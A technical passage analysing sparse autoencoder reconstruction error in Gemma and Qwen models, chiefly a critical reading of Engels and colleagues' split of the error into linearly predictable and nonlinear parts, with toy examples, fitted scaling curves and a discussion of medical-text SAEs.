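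A single strong direction is enough to raise R² well above the FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that one direction in Qwen-2.5-7B holds 99.9% of the variance but accounts for less than 0.3% of the SAEs' error. The FVU is 0.0004 overall but 0.33 in the other directions, so applying the bound to those directions gives an R² of at least about 0.33. The effect is much milder in Gemma Scope, where the median SAE's FVU is only a few per cent higher outside the strongest direction than overall. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, however, it is 1.56 times as high. If the ratio were the same at layer 20 for the tokens that Engels and colleagues used, the strongest direction could raise the lower bound on R² from 0.25 to as much as 0.39.

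The floor also affects comparisons between SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs better has a lower floor, so its R² can be lower even if its losses are spread just as unevenly over the directions. O'Neill and colleagues take a higher R² as a sign that the SAE has missed linear features, but it may only reflect a higher floor. The ratio of R² to FVU would measure more fairly how uneven the losses are, because it is 1 whenever they are even, whatever their size.

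## How the predictable share changes with width and sparsity

The lower R² of wider SAEs could mean that they leave less linear error or more nonlinear error. To separate the two, Engels and colleagues add the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much of the activation's variance is still unexplained:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + b*x + v)

The R² in this formula measures how well the sum predicts the activation. Subtracting the sum from the activation leaves e − (b*x + v), which is the nonlinear error. Its variance is the variance of the whole error times 1 − R², where R² is now the share of the error that the linear map predicts. Dividing by the variance of the activation gives

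nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − R²)

The linear error accounts for the rest, which equals FVU × R². For the toy SAE with an FVU of 0.15 and an R² of two thirds, the nonlinear FVU is 0.05 and the linear error contributes 0.10.

This identity holds exactly within a single coordinate. Across coordinates, it needs the variance-weighted R². Averaging both FVUs over the coordinates and then taking their ratio gives an R² that weights each coordinate by its FVU. Engels and colleagues report a plain average of R² instead, which makes the formula only approximate.

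### Trends across Gemma Scope

Engels and colleagues looked most closely at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have the most SAEs. At both layers, R² for the error vector falls as the dictionary widens and as L0 rises. The nonlinear FVU also falls as L0 rises, but it is roughly constant across widths at a given L0. According to the first version of the paper, a wider SAE has a smaller error, but the linear map predicts a smaller share of it, and these two effects cancel "almost exactly".

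At these layers, a wider dictionary lowers the total error by lowering the linear part. A higher L0 lowers both parts, and R² falls because the linear part shrinks faster. The toy SAE shows why L0 can affect the nonlinear part. With one active latent per token, it has a nonlinear FVU of 0.05, and with two it reconstructs every activation exactly.

Outside the middle layers, the nonlinear FVU falls slightly as width grows. The main text of the published version attributes this decrease to L0, but the appendix attributes it to width. Only width fits the contrast with the middle layers, because the nonlinear FVU falls with L0 there too. The nonlinear FVU may look constant at layers 12 and 20 partly because the total error changes less there. Zaher and colleagues found that the total error falls relatively slowly with width in the middle of both models and fastest at around five sixths of their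 depth.

These trends are based on few SAEs. Engels and colleagues plot them as heatmaps over width and L0, with a black dot for each real SAE and interpolated colours elsewhere. They warn that the heatmaps are "somewhat sparse". Layer 20 of the 9B model has SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents. Layers 9 and 31 have only three widths, and most other layers have two. Zaher and colleagues add that the amount of training varies with width in Gemma Scope, so a difference between a narrow and a wide SAE could be partly due to how long each was trained.

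### The fitted curves for layer 20

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the FVU as 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317), where W is the SAE width, and the nonlinear FVU as 0.122, which they assume does not depend on width. These fits divide the error into three parts. They call the part that shrinks as W grows "absent features", meaning features that a wider SAE would learn. The gap between the two constants, 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064, is linear error that remains at any width. The remaining 0.122 is the nonlinear error.

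The table gives the three parts at each width as fractions of the activation's variance. R² comes from the identity, as 1 − 0.122/FVU. The error of a least-squares reconstruction has an R² of at least the FVU, so the FVU column also gives the minimum R² to expect.

| Width | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | FVU | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 | 0.61 |
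| 32,768 | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.286 | 0.57 |
| 65,536 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.267 | 0.54 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 | 0.51 |
| 262,144 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.238 | 0.49 |
| 524,288 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.228 | 0.46 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.34 |

On these figures, absent features make up 40% of the error in the narrowest SAE and 15% in the widest. Halving their contribution takes about nine times as many latents. Even an SAE of unlimited width would leave some error, and a linear map could predict about a third of it.

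Over the seven widths, R² falls from 0.61 to 0.44 and the minimum falls from 0.31 to 0.22. The ratio of R² to FVU stays between 1.95 and 2.05. According to the fit, a wider SAE loses less overall, but its losses are spread over directions about as unevenly as a narrower one's. The fall in R² is roughly what one would expect if widening the dictionary reduced the loss in every direction by the same factor.

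### How firm the limit is

The last row of the table is an extrapolation. Engels and colleagues justify the horizontal line by saying the nonlinear FVU is constant over "multiple orders of magnitude" of width, but their widest SAE is only 64 times as wide as their narrowest. Their estimated limit for the FVU, 0.186, is well below the widest SAE's 0.219 and depends on how much the curve bends between the widths they tested.

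The limit is sensitive to small changes in the fitted values. Three points determine the curve's three constants, and the fitted values at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents reproduce the limit of 0.186. If the middle value were 2% higher, the limit would be 0.151, and the predictable share in the limit would be 0.19 instead of 0.34. If it were 2% lower, the limit would be 0.202 and the share 0.40. The actual fit uses seven widths, which should make it more stable. But the SAEs differ slightly in L0 and in training, and either difference could shift one value by a few per cent.

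It is also possible that the FVU has no floor. The nonlinear FVU would then have to fall eventually, since it can never exceed the FVU, and the horizontal line would be wrong for large enough SAEs. Zaher and colleagues were able to fit a floor at layer 20, but they write that showing whether it persists at infinite width would take SAEs of more widths at every layer.

The horizontal line may not fit the narrowest SAE. If that SAE's linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, as Engels and colleagues describe them elsewhere, its nonlinear FVU is about 0.155, well above the line's value of 0.122. The discrepancy could come from how Engels and colleagues average R² over coordinates, or the nonlinear FVU could fall as width increases, even at layer 20.

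### Whether width removes only linear error

If the nonlinear FVU stays constant while the FVU falls, the whole reduction comes from the linear error. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE has yet to learn must be in the linear error, since only that part shrinks as the SAE learns more features. This inference depends on the nonlinear error being the same error at every width, but its total could stay constant while its composition changes.

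In the toy case, widening the dictionary removes both kinds of error. The toy SAE cannot reconstruct the activation (4, 2) exactly because it can use only one of its two latents. Suppose we add a third latent that points along (4, 2) and remove the decoder bias. The SAE can then reconstruct all four activations exactly with at most one active latent per token, so the nonlinear FVU falls from 0.05 to zero. The third latent represents a combination of two features that the SAE already had. A real SAE could also use some of its extra latents for common combinations.

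Nonlinear error can also move between directions without changing in total. Consider a direction along which a least-squares SAE loses a share f of the variance, and suppose the error and the activation have the same principal axes. Along that direction, the linear error accounts for f² of the variance and the nonlinear error for f(1 − f). If a wider SAE lowers f from 0.9 to 0.6, the nonlinear error rises from 0.09 to 0.24. If it lowers f from 0.4 to 0.1 along another direction, the nonlinear error falls from 0.24 to 0.09. If both directions have equal variance, the total nonlinear error stays the same, even though the SAE reconstructs both better.

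Something like this could produce the horizontal line at layer 20. Suppose R² is exactly twice the FVU at every width, close to the ratio in the fit. Then

nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − 2·FVU)

This is a parabola with a maximum of 0.125 at an FVU of 0.25, where it is nearly flat. The seven SAEs lie on both sides of the maximum:

| Width | FVU | Nonlinear FVU if constant | Nonlinear FVU if R² = 2 × FVU |
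|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Limit | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.117 |

The factor of 2 comes from the fit, so the parabola does not predict the level of the nonlinear FVU. Given that level, though, it accounts for the flatness without assuming that there is error that a wider dictionary cannot remove. Differences of a few per cent would be hard to see in a heatmap.

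Training narrower SAEs could show whether the constant or the parabola better describes the nonlinear FVU. If the fitted curve holds below 16,384 latents, an SAE with about 3,000 latents and an L0 of 60 would have an FVU of 0.40. Its nonlinear FVU would be 0.122 under the constant and 0.08 under the parabola. Such an SAE would take little compute to train, but it would have fewer latents than the activation has dimensions and might behave differently for that reason.

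The parabola with a fixed factor of 2 doesn't describe the effect of L0. The SAE with 16,384 latents already has an FVU above 0.25, and lowering its L0 would raise the FVU further. On the parabola, its nonlinear FVU would then fall, but Engels and colleagues found that it rises as L0 falls. The ratio of R² to FVU must therefore depend on L0, even if it hardly depends on width. This is some evidence that the limit on active latents itself creates nonlinear error.

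### Evidence from single tokens and a simulation

Engels and colleagues also checked whether the average nonlinear error stays constant only because the error grows on some tokens and shrinks on others. They took 100 tokens from the Pile and the seven SAEs from layer 20 with an L0 near 60, fitted the linear map separately for each SAE, and plotted the norms of the linear and nonlinear errors for each token. As the SAE widens, the norm of the linear error on individual tokens shrinks, while the norm of the nonlinear error mostly stays the same.

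The plot makes an exchange between tokens unlikely, at least for this sample. It fits the view that each token has a certain amount of error that width doesn't remove. But a norm gives only the length of a vector, so the nonlinear error on a token could still point in a different direction for each SAE. Computing the cosine between the nonlinear errors of a narrow and a wide SAE on the same token would test this. A cosine near 1 would mean that the wide SAE fails in the same way as the narrow one.

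Engels and colleagues also tested their interpretation on artificial activations with known features. They treated the reconstructions of a layer 20 SAE with about 16,000 latents as activations, so that every "feature" was one of the SAE's latents. Then they passed these activations through the SAE again with some latents masked, which imitates a narrower dictionary. As they masked more latents, the total error grew but the nonlinear FVU stayed level. The linear map could make up for the missing latents, as their interpretation requires, but it could not do this for random vectors.

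The simulation supports the inference that increasing width removes linear error, because SAE latents resemble real features more than random vectors do. However, the masked latents were learned by a fairly narrow SAE, so they probably represent common or strong features. The features that only a million-latent SAE can learn are probably rarer and lower in variance. Since a linear map recovers low-variance features less well, some of the error from these features should be nonlinear, and learning them should reduce the nonlinear error.

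The evidence from layer 20 supports a weaker claim than the one in the fitted curves. Widening the dictionary from 16,000 to a million latents reduces mostly linear error, while the size of the nonlinear error changes little. It is still unknown whether the nonlinear error consists of the same failures at every width, and at layers outside the middle, its size changes too.

### Measurements since 2024

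O'Neill and colleagues appear to have made the only later measurement of how the predictable share varies with width. Their medical SAEs have the same seven widths, but L0 rises with width, so the results cannot separate the effects of width and L0. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error of these SAEs as smaller but more purely nonlinear. By the identity, a smaller error can have a larger nonlinear share and still a lower nonlinear FVU, so this description alone does not imply that these SAEs make more nonlinear error.

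No comparable measurements seem to exist for newer types of SAE, such as BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per token over a batch but let the number vary between tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing width. Both change how an SAE uses its latents, so the split between linear and nonlinear error could differ. The split also seems to be unmeasured for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's later set of SAEs for Gemma 3 models.

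Measurements of the predictable share in Gemma Scope 2 will have to account for a strong direction in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the FVU outside the largest direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU in these SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the direction lowers the total FVU and the nonlinear FVU by the same factor, so their ratio still gives the right R². But the minimum R² to expect is the FVU in the remaining directions. For an SAE with a total FVU of 0.20, that minimum would be about 0.42, and an R² of 0.5 would be only slightly above it.

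## Predicting the size of the error

SAEs reconstruct some tokens much less accurately than others. A linear function of the activation predicts these differences far better than it predicts the error vector. Engels and colleagues find the weights a and the constant a₀ that minimise

mean of (a·x + a₀ − ‖e‖²)²

The probe predicts a single number per token, the squared norm of the error. For Gemma 2 9B, it has 3,584 weights, compared with about 13 million for the map that predicts the error vector. Both use the same tokens and the same split into fitting and held-out data.

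Engels and colleagues report R² values from 70% to 95% across Gemma Scope. In their abstract they write "> 90%", which describes the upper part of that range. In the first version of the paper, they report 86% to 95% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, over all widths and values of L0. R² is much lower in the first and last layers than in the middle of the model.

Error norms are harder to predict for wider SAEs and for sparser ones (those with lower L0). The error vector is also harder to predict for wider SAEs, but easier for sparser ones.

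### Simpler predictors

The activation might predict the error norm only because it contains some simple quantity, such as its own norm. To check this, Engels and colleagues tried four other predictors on Gemma 2 9B, using the SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 near 60. The predictors were token identity, the number of latents active on the token, the activation's norm and the language model's loss. All four did significantly worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where token identity did best.

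A plausible explanation for the exception is that the activation in early layers depends mostly on the current token, so the error does too. A regression on token identity has a separate weight for every token in the vocabulary, so it can fit any pattern of error sizes across tokens. The activation probe has only 3,584 weights and must fit the error sizes for all tokens with one linear function. In later layers, the activation depends more on context, which token identity leaves out.

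### How a linear function can predict a squared length

It may seem odd that a linear function can predict a squared length at all. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions and makes no other errors. The first feature has strength 4 when present and the second has strength 2. Write w₁ and w₂ for their strengths on a given token. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error norm is w₁² + w₂². A probe that gives the first direction a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 2 predicts 4w₁ + 2w₂:

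| Missing features present | w₁² + w₂² | 4w₁ + 2w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 16 | 16 |
| Second only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

The prediction is exact because each strength takes only two values. If w is always 0 or 4, then w² equals 4w. Engels and colleagues prove this for any number of perpendicular features that are either off or at a fixed strength. The best probe is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's fixed strength.

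Real features are not exactly perpendicular, so the squared length also contains products such as w₁w₂, which a linear function cannot reproduce. The loss of accuracy can be small. If the two directions in the example are 60 degrees apart, the squared length with both features present is 28 instead of 20. If each feature is present on half of all tokens, independently of the other, the best linear prediction still has an R² of 0.97. The products matter even less when features are rarely present together.

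Engels and colleagues tested the mechanism on vectors with known components, the reconstructions of a layer 20 SAE with 131,072 latents. They subtracted the decoder bias, so that each reconstruction was purely a sum of latents, and fitted a probe to predict the reconstruction's squared length from the reconstruction itself. The probe's dot product with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activity, as the derivation predicts. This shows that the mechanism works for realistic, slightly overlapping directions, but not that the error is made of such directions. One could test that second claim by checking whether the error-norm probe of a narrow SAE aligns with latents that only a wider SAE has.

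### What kind of activity the probe detects

For normally distributed vectors with a mean of zero, the probe can do no better than predict the average squared length, so its R² is 0. Every vector x is as likely as −x, which has the same length. All third moments (averages of products of three coordinates) are therefore zero, and so is the covariance between the squared length and any coordinate, which is a sum of third moments.

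The result for the error's size is harder to dismiss than the one for the error vector, because a least-squares reconstruction always has a partly predictable error vector, with an R² at least equal to the FVU, but the error's size need not be linearly predictable at all. For example, when a standard normal variable x is rounded to one bit, the error is −0.30 at x = 0.5 and 0.30 at x = −0.5. A linear function of x predicts 36% of the error's variance but none of the variance in its squared size.

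The probe needs asymmetry. Take a single feature with strength w and average strength m, and suppose the SAE lacks it but has a decoder bias that makes up for the average. The error is then w − m, and the R² of predicting its square from w is

R² = skewness² / (kurtosis − 1)

Skewness and kurtosis are the averages of (w − m)³ and (w − m)⁴, divided by the third and fourth powers of the standard deviation, respectively. For several independent features with perpendicular directions, the overall R² is an average of the single-feature R² values, with more weight on features whose squared error varies more.

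The table gives R² for several distributions of w, with and without subtracting the mean:

| Distribution of w | R² for w² | R² for (w − m)² |
|---|---|---|
| Present on 1% of tokens, fixed strength | 1 | 1 |
| Present on 1% of tokens, exponentially distributed strength | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poisson with mean 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Poisson with mean 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Normal with mean 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column applies to SAE errors, which average roughly zero. Its values are high only for features that are usually absent and always act in the same direction when present. So a high R² for the error norm is evidence that the activation contains sparse, one-sided features.

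The left-hand column is less informative. A Poisson variable w with mean 100 is almost never zero and is nearly symmetric about its mean, yet w predicts w² almost perfectly because squaring is close to linear over a narrow range far from zero. Engels and colleagues find that the activation predicts its own squared norm almost perfectly, and they call this reassuring for the hypothesis that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. But a large average activation could produce the same result without any sparse features, so the result is weaker evidence for that hypothesis.

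The Poisson distribution with mean 1 is the paper's second example, and its printed result contains a mistake. Engels and colleagues derive a general formula for the correlation between the prediction and the squared length. When every mean is 1, the formula gives 6/√44, or about 0.90, but the text has 6/√66, or about 0.73. Squaring the correct value gives an R² of 0.82 instead of about 0.55. The correction helps their argument, because the probe works better with varying strengths than the printed figure suggests.

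### Whether the error must consist of missing features

Engels and colleagues conclude that error norms are predictable because the errors "mostly consist of almost orthogonal sparsely occurring not yet learned SAE features". They use the same idea to explain why error norms are harder to predict for wider SAEs. A wider SAE has fewer features left to learn, so more of its error consists of the dense component and introduced error, whose sizes they expect to be less predictable.

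The paper's breakdown of the error gives reason to doubt that the error's size is predictable mostly because of missing features. In the curves fitted at layer 20, features that a wider SAE would learn account for 40% of the error at 16,384 latents and only 15% at about a million, while the R² for the error norm never falls below 86%. Missing features could still explain the high R² if they caused most of the variation in error size between tokens despite contributing little to the average error. Otherwise, the size of the rest of the error must be predictable too.

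A linear probe could easily predict the squared error norm even if the SAE had a latent for every feature. Suppose the SAE gets each feature's direction slightly wrong, so that every feature present adds a small error in proportion to its strength. If these errors point in unrelated directions, they are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and their squared lengths nearly add up. The squared error norm is then approximately a weighted sum of squared feature strengths, just as it is when features are missing.

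A limit on active latents can have a similar effect. The toy SAE that can use only one of its two latents at a time has its largest error when both features are present, and a linear function predicts two thirds of the variance in its squared error norm. In both cases the activation contains the sparse features, but all of the error is introduced error. The probe may only be detecting how many features are present, since the SAE can make more errors on a token with more features.

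The number of active latents predicts the error norm much less well than the activation does. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which every feature adds the same amount of error. A version in which some features add much more error than others is still possible, because the probe on the activation can give each direction its own weight. The norm of the nonlinear error is harder to predict than that of the whole error, which Engels and colleagues take as a sign that the nonlinear error contains more introduced error.

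### Predicting a wider SAE's errors from a narrower one's

An SAE's error norms can also be predicted from those of another SAE. Engels and colleagues took the seven layer 20 SAEs with an L0 near 60 and formed every pair of a narrower and a wider one. For each pair, they looked for the single number c that minimises

mean of (c × narrower SAE's error norm − wider SAE's error norm)²

R² is high for all pairs of SAEs, though it is lower when their widths differ more. Most of the tokens that an SAE with 16,000 latents reconstructs badly are also reconstructed badly by an SAE with a million latents.

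The paper's explanation is that the dense component and introduced error hardly change with width. These parts already dominate the error of an SAE with 16,000 latents, so a wider SAE's error is similar but slightly smaller. This does not fit well with the paper's explanation of the linear probe, which requires the error to consist mostly of missing features.

However, this result does not require part of the error to stay constant as the dictionary widens. If the error consisted entirely of missing features, and widening the dictionary removed the same share of it on every token, one scalar would predict the wider SAE's error norms perfectly. A high R² shows that tokens keep their relative difficulty as the dictionary widens, which could happen whether or not part of the error stays constant.

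Engels and colleagues looked for a floor on individual tokens by adding a second predictor, the squared norm of the narrower SAE's nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error contains most of the introduced error, its size should help to predict what remains in a wider SAE. The second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5% in relative terms, so if the first predictor had an R² of 0.90, adding the second would raise it to at most 0.905. They say this validates their hypothesis, but such a small gain is weak support. They do not compare it with the gain from a different second predictor, such as the activation norm.

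The scalar relation is more useful for forecasting than the linear probe. Fitting the probe requires errors from the SAE whose errors it predicts, and once that SAE exists, one can run it and measure them. With the scalar relation, one can use a narrow SAE's error norms to predict which tokens will have the highest error in a wide SAE without training the wide one, because multiplying every norm by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Engels and colleagues list this as a practical application.

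Forecasting the sizes themselves also requires the scalar, which a scaling curve could supply. At layer 20, the fitted curve implies that increasing the width from 16,384 latents to about a million shrinks squared error norms to about 70% of their previous size, on average. Someone who cares about a particular kind of text could check how badly a narrow SAE reconstructs it before training a wide one. They could not use the forecast to predict which features the wider SAE will learn. The forecast is also untested outside one layer of one model, or for increases in width of more than 64 times.

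### Tokens with very large activations

A few extreme tokens could inflate all these R² values, especially the linear probe's, because its target is already a squared length and the regression squares deviations from it again. If a small group of tokens had very large errors, a probe could explain most of the variance just by identifying that group.

Some models do have such tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 1.88% of tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B have very large norms, and that their squared error outside the activation's largest direction averages 18 times that of ordinary tokens. If the squared errors of ordinary tokens had a standard deviation of half their mean, and those of the large-norm tokens were all equal, the difference between the two groups would account for 96% of the total variance. A probe could then reach an R² of 0.96 without predicting any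 of the variation among the other 98% of tokens.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, describe an even larger failure in Qwen3-8B. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, a standard BatchTopK SAE returned reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the activations, and its errors had 185 times the activations' variance. They also report that the same SAE explains 77% of the variance overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 185-fold figure if both come from the same set of tokens, so the size of the failure is uncertain. They attribute the failure to the encoder, which scores each latent by a dot product, so a longer activation raises the scores even if its direction stays the same.

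Tokens with large norms do not always have large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, when error along the largest direction is excluded, large-norm tokens have less than half the squared error of ordinary tokens. Large-norm tokens would not inflate R² in the same way in those models.

The largest direction of variance probably affects the Gemma results less than it would affect results for Qwen, because Engels and colleagues left out the start of every passage. A similar cut would not be enough for every model. Leaving out only the first position reduces the largest direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but that share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

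Some of the effect remains in Gemma Scope's SAEs. If they reconstruct the largest direction almost perfectly, the FVUs that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports without special tokens imply that this direction accounts for about 20% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 36% at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. But the measurements come from passages of at most 128 tokens, so every token would fall within the 200 that Engels and colleagues removed.

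Engels and colleagues found that the activation norm alone predicts the error norm significantly worse than the full activation does, especially in later layers. This is the best evidence that the high R² doesn't come from a few tokens with huge activations and huge errors. If it did, the activation norm would separate those tokens from the rest and predict the error norm nearly as well as the full activation.

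This comparison would miss tokens that have ordinary activations but unusually large errors, and no published test seems to cover them. One could test their effect by measuring R² again without the 1% of tokens with the largest errors, or by predicting the logarithm of the error norm, which gives extreme values less weight. The same checks would be useful for the scalar relation, since a few tokens that every SAE reconstructs very badly could raise its R² too.

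## Missing features as the explanation

Engels and colleagues explain their results with a model of what an activation contains. In this model, an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component:

x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + dense(x)

Here yᵢ is the direction of feature i, and wᵢ is its strength on the token, which is usually zero. The dense component is everything that does not take this form, such as Gaussian noise or nonlinear features. Engels and colleagues assume that it doesn't fit into any low-dimensional linear subspace, so an SAE with few active latents cannot learn it. (Deng and colleagues propose a dense component that does fit into one.)

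They also assume that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, but with slightly wrong strengths ŵᵢ and directions ŷᵢ. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation then leaves

e = dense(x) + Σ(i ≤ m) (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σ(i > m) wᵢyᵢ

The sum up to m is the introduced error, and the sum beyond m is the missing features. Engels and colleagues define the error as the activation minus the reconstruction, but mistakenly write the introduced error with the opposite sign. The mistake does not change the size of the introduced error, but it reverses the error's correlation with the features. If an SAE makes a feature 10% too weak, a tenth of that feature stays in the error with a positive sign, where it looks just like a weak missing feature.

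The distinction between introduced error and missing features is also unclear because the model assigns each latent exactly one feature. Wider SAEs learn some new features, but they also split existing latents into finer ones. Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent for maths, and a wider one has latents for geometry and topology instead. On a token about geometry, the narrow SAE's error could be described either as a missing geometry feature or as a maths latent that points in a slightly wrong direction.

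### When a linear map can find missing features

If the missing features and the dense component lie in a subspace perpendicular to every learned feature, projecting the activation onto that subspace returns exactly those two parts of the error. If the introduced error is also unpredictable from the activation, the best linear map b* is this projection, and the nonlinear error is the introduced error. If no such subspace exists, the map recovers only part of the missing features and the dense component, so the nonlinear error is an upper bound on the introduced error.

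A subspace strictly perpendicular to the learned features is unlikely to exist, because the 16,384 latents almost certainly span all 3,584 dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call the subspace "almost orthogonal". This explanation requires more than each missing feature being nearly perpendicular to each learned one.

Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, or an angle of 89 degrees. But these overlaps add up across 131,072 features of equal variance, so a linear map could predict less than 3% of the error in the earlier example with one missing feature.

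What matters is the ratio ρ of the missing feature's variance to the variance of the interference. The interference is what the other features add to the best linear readout of the missing one. For a single missing feature that is uncorrelated with the rest of the activation,

R² = ρ / (1 + ρ)

An R² of one half requires a ρ of 1, so the missing feature must vary as much as everything that interferes with it. This is a much stronger assumption than small cosines, because the learned features together must have little variance along the directions of the missing ones.

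A sparse method can recover features that a linear map cannot. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of nonzero features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features. Sparse optimisation can work with a roughly linear number. A wider SAE might therefore learn features that b* misses, and these features would count as nonlinear error until the SAE learned them.

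### The simulation with masked latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Engels and colleagues tested their model of the error in the earlier simulation, which uses an SAE's latents as the known features and masks some of them to imitate missing features. To imitate the other two parts of the error, they added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations for the dense component and to the SAE's output for introduced error.

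They then estimated both kinds of noise from the regression. Their estimate of the introduced error is the nonlinear FVU. Their estimate of the dense component is the linear error that would remain at unlimited width, which is 0.064 of the variance in the fitted curves for real activations at layer 20. Across the noise levels they tried, the correlations were:

| Noise added to | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
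|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations (dense component) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SAE output (introduced error) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence because the simulation's design makes a high value likely. The simulated noise is drawn independently of the activation, so it can't be predicted from the activation and always ends up in the nonlinear error. Real introduced error depends on the activation and can be partly predictable, as in the toy SAE. The simulation therefore relies on the model's most doubtful assumption, that introduced error is unpredictable.

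The 0.98 is more informative because it shows that a linear map can pick out noise inside the activation while making up for masked latents. The separation is not perfect, and Engels and colleagues note that the 0.14 may mean some of the dense component ends up in the nonlinear error. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. An estimate that was always half the true amount would still have a correlation of 1, so the table gives little reason to trust the specific values of 0.064 and 0.122 at layer 20.

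A test on an SAE's own latents can show that the method works for features resembling the learned ones, but it can't show that the missing features do resemble them. If the missing features are rarer and weaker, a linear map would recover them less well.

### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Dorrell derives conditions on the features that a dictionary can leave in its error if it minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ. If a missing feature's direction overlaps with that of an existing latent, the SAE could lower its squared error by making the latent's activity follow the feature a little. The activity can move up or down on tokens where the latent is already active, but it can only move up where the latent is inactive, so following the feature there raises the latent's overall activity and increases the penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no such change lowers the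 sum of the squared error and the penalty.

Let s be the missing feature's strength minus its average, σ² its variance, and θ the angle between its direction and the latent's. The condition is

(λ/σ²) · min s ≤ −cos θ ≤ (λ/σ²) · max s

where the minimum and maximum run over tokens on which the latent is inactive.

To see what this allows, take a feature that is present on a share p of tokens with fixed strength a, and suppose it is sometimes absent when the latent is inactive. Its average is pa and its variance is p(1 − p)a², so the left-hand inequality becomes

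cos θ ≤ λ / (a(1 − p))

With λ = 1 and a rare feature of strength 10, the cosine between the feature and any latent can be at most about 0.1. A strong missing feature must therefore be nearly perpendicular to each latent or point away from it, while a weak one can overlap more. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that missing features are nearly perpendicular to the latents. But the limit applies to each latent separately, and many tiny overlaps can still add up to a lot of interference.

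Whether a missing feature can stay in the error also depends on how it occurs with other features. It can stay there if it varies widely while each latent is inactive. Dorrell's example of a partial dependence is "yellow", which is strong only in "daytime" and weak otherwise. A dictionary with a daytime latent can leave out yellow unless the two directions point away from each other. However, a dictionary with a dog latent cannot leave the earlier example, "labrador", entirely in the error.

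Dorrell tested the condition on SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each of the 50 largest directions of the error, he calculated the smallest penalty at which every latent would satisfy the condition. He then divided the largest of these 50 penalties by the penalty used in training. A ratio above 1 means existing latents should have absorbed some of the error.

| Text | Ratio |
|---|---|
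| OpenWebText (the training text), C4, and English, German and French Wikipedia | 0.19–0.35 |
| The Pile | 0.45–0.81 |
| Code | 1.0–1.9 |

On code, the SAE with 24,576 latents is a borderline case, with four latents over the limit by 1% to 5%. An SAE with 768 latents clearly fails, with 18 latents over the limit. All the latents over the limit align with the largest direction of the error on code, which has indentation spaces at one end and fragments of variable names at the other. In web text, most of these latents respond to formatting or to pieces of curly quotation marks, but in code they respond to whitespace. The SAE leaves out structure in code that its existing latents could have captured.

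An SAE can pass the test, and even be optimal for its size and penalty, while lacking many features. The test detects only error that existing latents should have absorbed. The SAE with 768 latents passes on its training text, although it must lack many features that the SAE with 24,576 latents has. Dorrell assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, which Gemma Scope does not use. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

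### SAEs trained on medical text

If linear error comes from missing features, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should have less linear error than one with the same number of latents trained on broad text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion*, argue that a fixed number of latents forces SAEs trained on broad text to favour common, general patterns. They say that up to 70–80% of the error of such SAEs is linearly predictable. Engels and colleagues found at most 72%, and the fitted curves imply 44% to 61% at layer 20.

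For the medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill and colleagues collected about 195,000 examples, of which 183,000 came from a dataset of entrance-exam questions. They formatted each example as a question, its options, the correct answer and any explanation. Besides the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, they trained SAEs of two sizes for layer 20 of the 2B model, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents and a target L0 of 20. All are JumpReLU SAEs, like Gemma Scope's.

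The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every L0. Substituting their reconstructions for the activations also degraded the language model's predictions less. In the 9B model, both their error vector and their error norm were less linearly predictable. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs learned linear features that Gemma Scope lacks.

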